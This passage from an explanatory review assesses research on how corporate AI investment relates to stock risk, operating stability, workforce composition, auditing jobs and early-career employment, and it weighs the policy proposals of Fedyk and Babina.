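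A new round of scoring could also make the opposite error and count marketing staff as AI workers if they start to list chatbots among their skills. Installation records would better capture AI that firms buy, but Acharya and colleagues' data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Neither study shows whether generative AI has the same effects.

### Risk and stability

Investors care about a firm's risk as well as its growth. Market beta measures how strongly a stock moves with the whole market. A stock with a beta of 1.2 tends to rise 12 percent when the market rises 10 percent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI investment was associated with a beta about 0.05 higher in 2010–2018. When the market moves 10 percent, that adds half a percentage point to the stock's expected move. The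 average beta in the sample fell by 0.17 over the period, so for many firms that invested in AI, beta still fell, but by less than at other firms. These figures and those below come from the October 2025 draft.

The effect was about twice as large on days when the market did well (0.08) as on days when it did poorly (0.04). The co-authors attribute this to AI giving firms growth options, which are chances to expand later that are worth most in a boom. For example, a company that can design products faster gains more from strong demand. Total volatility did not change, because movements specific to each firm seem to have shrunk.

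In *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, slides from a workshop discussion of the paper, Simona Abis objects that the results do not quite fit either of the main theories of growth options. One predicts a change in total volatility and a bubble in stock prices. The other predicts that the stocks of firms with many growth options will move together, whereas the stocks of firms that invested in AI came to move more closely with those of all kinds of firms. Abis suggests that AI may work through several channels at once.

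Abis also noted that stocks of firms that invest heavily in anything tend to move together, so an analysis that ignores this could wrongly credit AI. The October 2025 draft includes the test Abis proposed, which uses a model with six sources of stock returns, and the AI effect remains. Two objections to the measure itself are harder to dismiss. First, skill scores draw on postings from the whole period, so a tool that became part of AI only in 2016 already counts as AI in 2010. The measure might therefore identify firms that adopt any new technology early. Second, the co-authors remove AI-related skills when they measure investment in other information technology, so they may understate that investment and make AI look more unusual than it is. Abis recommended a hand-picked list of purely AI skills, but such a list made little difference in the growth study.

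In *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025) found steadier sales, earnings and cash flows at firms that invested more in AI. These firms can still have a higher beta because their stock prices also reflect hopes for products that do not exist yet, and those hopes can rise and fall with the market even when sales are steady.

Fontanelli, Guerini and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI and productivity growth dynamics*, studied 7,915 French firms with at least ten employees, 1,200 of which used AI for prediction in 2018. Productivity growth varied 6 to 10 percent more from year to year at the AI users than at similar firms. To check whether the AI users had already been less stable, the researchers looked at 2007–2012, before AI was widespread, and found no statistically significant difference. But the estimate for those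 years was about 8 percent, almost as large as the main result though less precise, so some of the instability may predate the firms' use of AI.

Productivity growth is also a different quantity from sales or cash flow, so a firm with steady sales can have erratic productivity if its workforce or equipment changes abruptly. In the French data, the extra volatility appeared at firms that bought AI from outside but not at firms that built their own. It was smaller at buyers that employed more computing specialists. The American measure identifies firms with AI specialists on staff, which are more like the French builders than the buyers.

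## Jobs and AI policy

In July 2025, Fedyk and Babina wrote for a general audience at Brookings that AI had not yet caused widespread job loss. They said firms that invested in AI had added staff but changed whom they hired, with more graduates, more people with technical training and a smaller share of managers. They allowed for exceptions in certain occupations, most clearly auditing, which Fedyk had studied. Nearly all their evidence on hiring predates ChatGPT, so newer studies are important for judging whether their view still holds.

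### Whom the firms hired

The hiring figures come from the same resumes that the four co-authors used to study growth. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (2022), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues sorted the employees of 1,218 public firms outside the technology sector by education, field of study and rank, and compared 2010 with 2018. Both the paper and the Brookings article give the results as percentages, but the paper's regression tables show that they are percentage points. The "3.7% increase" in college-educated workers, for example, means a rise from 30 to 33.7 percent of staff, not from 30 to 31.1 percent.

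| Group of employees | Change in share of staff for one standard deviation more AI investment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| College degree (associate or bachelor's) | +3.7 |
| Master's degree | +2.9 |
| Doctorate | +0.6 |
| No college degree | -7.3 |
| Latest degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | +1.9 |
| Junior staff | +1.6 |
| Team leads and middle managers | -0.8 |
| Senior managers | -0.8 |

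These firms also grew, so a smaller share need not mean fewer people. In the growth study, one standard deviation more AI investment goes with 18 percent more employment. At that rate, a company with 1,000 workers, half of them without a degree, would grow to 1,180, of whom 42.7 percent, or 504, would lack a degree. Nearly all the additional jobs would have gone to graduates, but people without a degree would not necessarily have lost jobs. By the same arithmetic, the company would employ more managers than before. This is reassuring for existing employees but much less so for job seekers without a degree.

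The smaller share of managers was hard to predict, because growing companies often add layers of management. Babina and colleagues favor the theory that technology makes knowledge easier to obtain, so employees solve more problems themselves and each manager can supervise more people. The shift remained when the co-authors adjusted for sales growth, but it is small compared with the general trend. Across the sample, senior managers' average share of staff fell by 4.5 percentage points and middle managers' share rose by 4.3, although Brookings describes both as more or less flat.

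The education figures are less reliable than the seniority figures. The 2022 manuscript's summary statistics include impossible values for 2010. The share of workers without a degree is negative at more than a tenth of the firms, and the share with a college degree is above 100 percent at a few. Apparently the counts of degree holders did not match the headcounts. The regressions give more weight to firms with many resumes, which may reduce the effect of these errors. Job postings offer some support for the education results, since firms that invested more in AI raised their schooling requirements by about half a year relative to other firms. But the average firm's requirement in the same postings fell by 3.6 years, which is also implausible.

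The increase in technical degrees was no longer statistically significant when the co-authors used their instrument based on ties to universities strong in AI, but the changes in education and seniority held up.

### Auditors

Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) studied auditing in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, using more than 310,000 resumes from the 36 largest US audit firms, covering 2010 to 2019, and interviews with 17 partners at the eight largest. They measured audit quality mainly by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts its auditor had already checked. About 14 percent of the accounts in the sample needed one. When an audit firm's share of AI workers had risen by one standard deviation more over three years (0.07 percentage points), the accounts it checked were 5 percentage points less likely to need restating, so roughly 9 percent did instead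 of 14. They report this as a 5.0 percent reduction, but a fall from 14 to 9 percent is a reduction of more than a third.

Audit fees were 0.9 percent lower after one year and 2.1 percent lower after three. Staff numbers fell later, with 3.6 percent fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1 percent fewer after four. The reduction was at the junior level, where it reached 11.8 percent in the fourth year, and the study found no significant change among managers and partners. One of the partners had warned that efficiency gains arrive "not one year, but years later."

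An audit is a single product with rigid rules, so audit firms have little room to invent new products that would need more staff. A public company needs one audit a year however cheap audits become, so lower fees bring in little extra business. Auditing also suits AI unusually well. Auditors check a sample of a company's transactions, and Fedyk told Discovering Academia that software that flags suspicious ones may let them check fewer. Each auditor can then handle more clients. She named healthcare and law as other fields that might benefit in similar ways, though she described AI there as a tool to help skilled people.

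Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, dispute that AI displaces auditors at all. They compared 648 offices of 163 firms before and after the offices hired AI specialists. Offices that hired them gained 4.3 percent more auditor jobs than offices that had not yet done so, mostly in the junior and middle ranks. Law and Shen also object that Fedyk found slower growth, which is compatible with a rising number of auditors. The total did rise in the 2022 paper's figures, from about 54,000 accounting staff at the 36 firms in 2010 to 99,000 in 2019. When the interviewers asked her, Fedyk recalled that the total had probably declined slightly, but the paper shows no decline. Her study can show at most that firms with more AI specialists ended up with fewer auditors than they would otherwise have had.

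Comparing offices can miss the effects of AI developed elsewhere in the firm. Fedyk and colleagues found that audit firms develop AI centrally, with more than half of the specialists in New York, California, Washington, Illinois and Texas. If a team in New York builds a tool and an office in Ohio then needs fewer junior auditors, Law and Shen would count the Ohio office as one without AI. The partners they interviewed did say that local offices decide whether to use the tools, but an office can use a tool without hiring a specialist. Comparing whole firms avoids this problem but leaves only 36 firms to compare. Law and Shen also report that Fedyk and colleagues' staffing result weakens unless the analysis adjusts for both firm size and membership of the Big Four, the largest audit firms, and these two factors overlap heavily. Both studies found that AI made audits more reliable, but whether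 it reduced the number of auditing jobs remains unsettled.

### Newer evidence on jobs

A firm's headcount can rise while AI takes over some of its work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in data from 2010 to 2023. They used AI specialists' resumes to work out what each firm's AI applications did, then searched standard job descriptions for similar tasks. Firms later asked less often for the skills those tasks require. An occupation whose tasks were one standard deviation more exposed to AI lost about 14.5 percent of its share of the firm's employment over five years.

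Much of AI's effect on employment in an occupation depended on how many of its tasks AI could do. A chatbot that handles most of a customer service agent's work reduces the need for agents, but software that only files expense reports leaves people more time for the rest of their job. Occupations whose exposure to AI was concentrated in a few tasks therefore did better. Firms that adopted AI also grew, and the net effect on employment was modest. Even the worst-hit fields (business, finance and engineering) lost only about 2 percent of their employment share in five years.

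Using an adapted version of Fedyk's university instrument, Hampole and colleagues also found that firms adopting AI add staff. Unlike her, they found higher productivity as well. The labor replacement they measured would not show up in a firm's total headcount. But their data mostly predate generative AI, so evidence on chatbots has to come from other studies.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The study found that since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, employment of early-career workers has fallen markedly in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in the same jobs has held steady or grown. One rival explanation is the rise in US interest rates, which began in March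 2022. Two other studies found that hiring in exposed occupations turned down after that but before ChatGPT's release. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors added controls for such influences, the decline became notable only in 2024. The later date makes AI a more plausible cause, because the models of 2022 could do much less.

Fedyk's finding that firms investing in AI employ a larger share of junior staff does not answer this. In the workforce paper, "junior" means anyone who manages nobody, including a programmer with twenty years' experience, so a firm could raise its junior share and still stop hiring new graduates. Her audit study is closer to the payroll evidence because the people affected in that study were analysts and associates.

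The most direct evidence that firms buy AI instead of labor comes from their spending on freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens 2026) uses spending records from Ramp, an expense-management company where Stevens is a director. All the firms in the study paid for online labor marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022, but three years later more than half spent nothing on them. Among the firms that had relied on these marketplaces most, each dollar cut from this spending was accompanied by only three cents more spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In the next most reliant group, it was 30 cents, and Stevens expects the true figure to be between the two.

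Stevens takes these ratios as a sign of large savings, but they could also mean that much of the fall in contractor spending had other causes. Firms that spent unusually heavily on contractors in early 2022 would probably have cut back somewhat anyway, and the ratio treats every dollar cut as labor that AI replaced. Stevens acknowledges that it also leaves out the cost of the engineers and computing a firm may need to use AI. Contractors are not on the payroll, so a company can drop them while its own staff grows. In a later study that Stevens co-wrote, which SIEPR cites, employment at firms that adopted AI rose by 10 percent in two years.

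Finance executives expect AI to cause small job losses overall. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 of them near the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Weighted to represent the US economy, the answers imply that AI will reduce employment by just under 0.4 percent in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs, with three quarters of the losses in finance and high-skill services. These are forecasts, and executives may find it hard to separate AI's effect from other influences on hiring. The survey does support Fedyk's account of how AI benefits firms. Gains in sales per worker were associated mainly with better products and reaching more customers, and had no robust link to cutting labor costs.

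The survey's results by firm size differ from her findings for the 2010s, when AI investment was associated with more hiring at large public firms but not at the smallest ones. In the survey, firms with at least 500 employees expect AI to reduce their staff by 0.7 percent on average, while smaller firms expect slight growth.

Fedyk and Babina's evidence concerns firms that hired specialists in the 2010s, mostly to build prediction tools. It can hold for those firms even if chatbots that anyone can subscribe to are now keeping graduates from getting their first jobs. Fedyk and Babina wrote that displacement seemed confined to select sectors and occupations. That may still be true, but software developers and customer service agents work in almost every industry.

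Growth at individual firms also doesn't show what happens to total employment, because a firm can grow at its rivals' expense. French manufacturers that bought robots hired more people while employment in their industries fell, according to a study that Brookings cites. Fedyk and Babina looked for the same pattern with AI. Once they included private companies, employment in industries that invested more in AI still grew, but only weakly. The best evidence on total employment since ChatGPT's release is in SIEPR's brief. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Fedyk and Babina's main claim, that there has been no widespread job loss, therefore still fits the data, though it gives new graduates in exposed occupations little reassurance.

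### Policy proposals

At Brookings, Fedyk and Babina ask governments to invest in technical and digital education, retrain displaced mid-career workers, monitor competition and give smaller firms access to more data. They propose no rules for AI systems themselves. In the late-2024 interview with Discovering Academia, a host asked whether regulators could keep pace with the new products that AI makes possible. Fedyk replied that her team had not "looked at regulation at all yet" and called it an interesting open question.

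Monitoring competition is the policy that follows most directly from her research, because of her findings on concentration. Markups had not risen, but she thinks higher prices may be just a matter of time. That possibility is a good reason to collect price data but would be a poor reason to break companies up.

The argument for education is reasonable, but the fact that AI-investing firms hired graduates does not show that a training program would get other people hired there. Fedyk herself is suspicious of technical staff trained by an online course, which gives some reason for doubt. The emphasis on technical subjects is also debatable, because the increase in technical degrees was one of the less robust results and engineering is among the fields where Hampole and colleagues found the largest losses. However, SIEPR reports that job postings for software developers have grown faster than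 those for other occupations over the past year.

Mid-career retraining has the least support in her data. She found displacement in only one industry, auditing, where it affected junior staff. Help for people who cannot find a first job would fit that evidence better.

The proposal on data starts from open banking, rules that let customers share their bank records with other financial companies. Babina and a different group of co-authors found that such rules led to more new financial technology firms and more innovation. Fedyk and Babina think large firms gain more from AI partly because they own more data, so they would extend the idea. Fedyk said in the interview that anyone can use a general chatbot, but a model for a company's particular problem works better with a lot of the company's own data. Her research does not establish that data was the reason larger firms gained more, since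 they also have more money to turn an invention into a product.

Small firms may also need less help now that they can rent models that others have trained. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, compared with $258 at large firms, although spending does not guarantee a benefit. Data is also unusually easy to share in banking, because customers have an obvious claim to their own records and the records are similar from one bank to the next. Neither is true of sensor readings from a manufacturer's machines.
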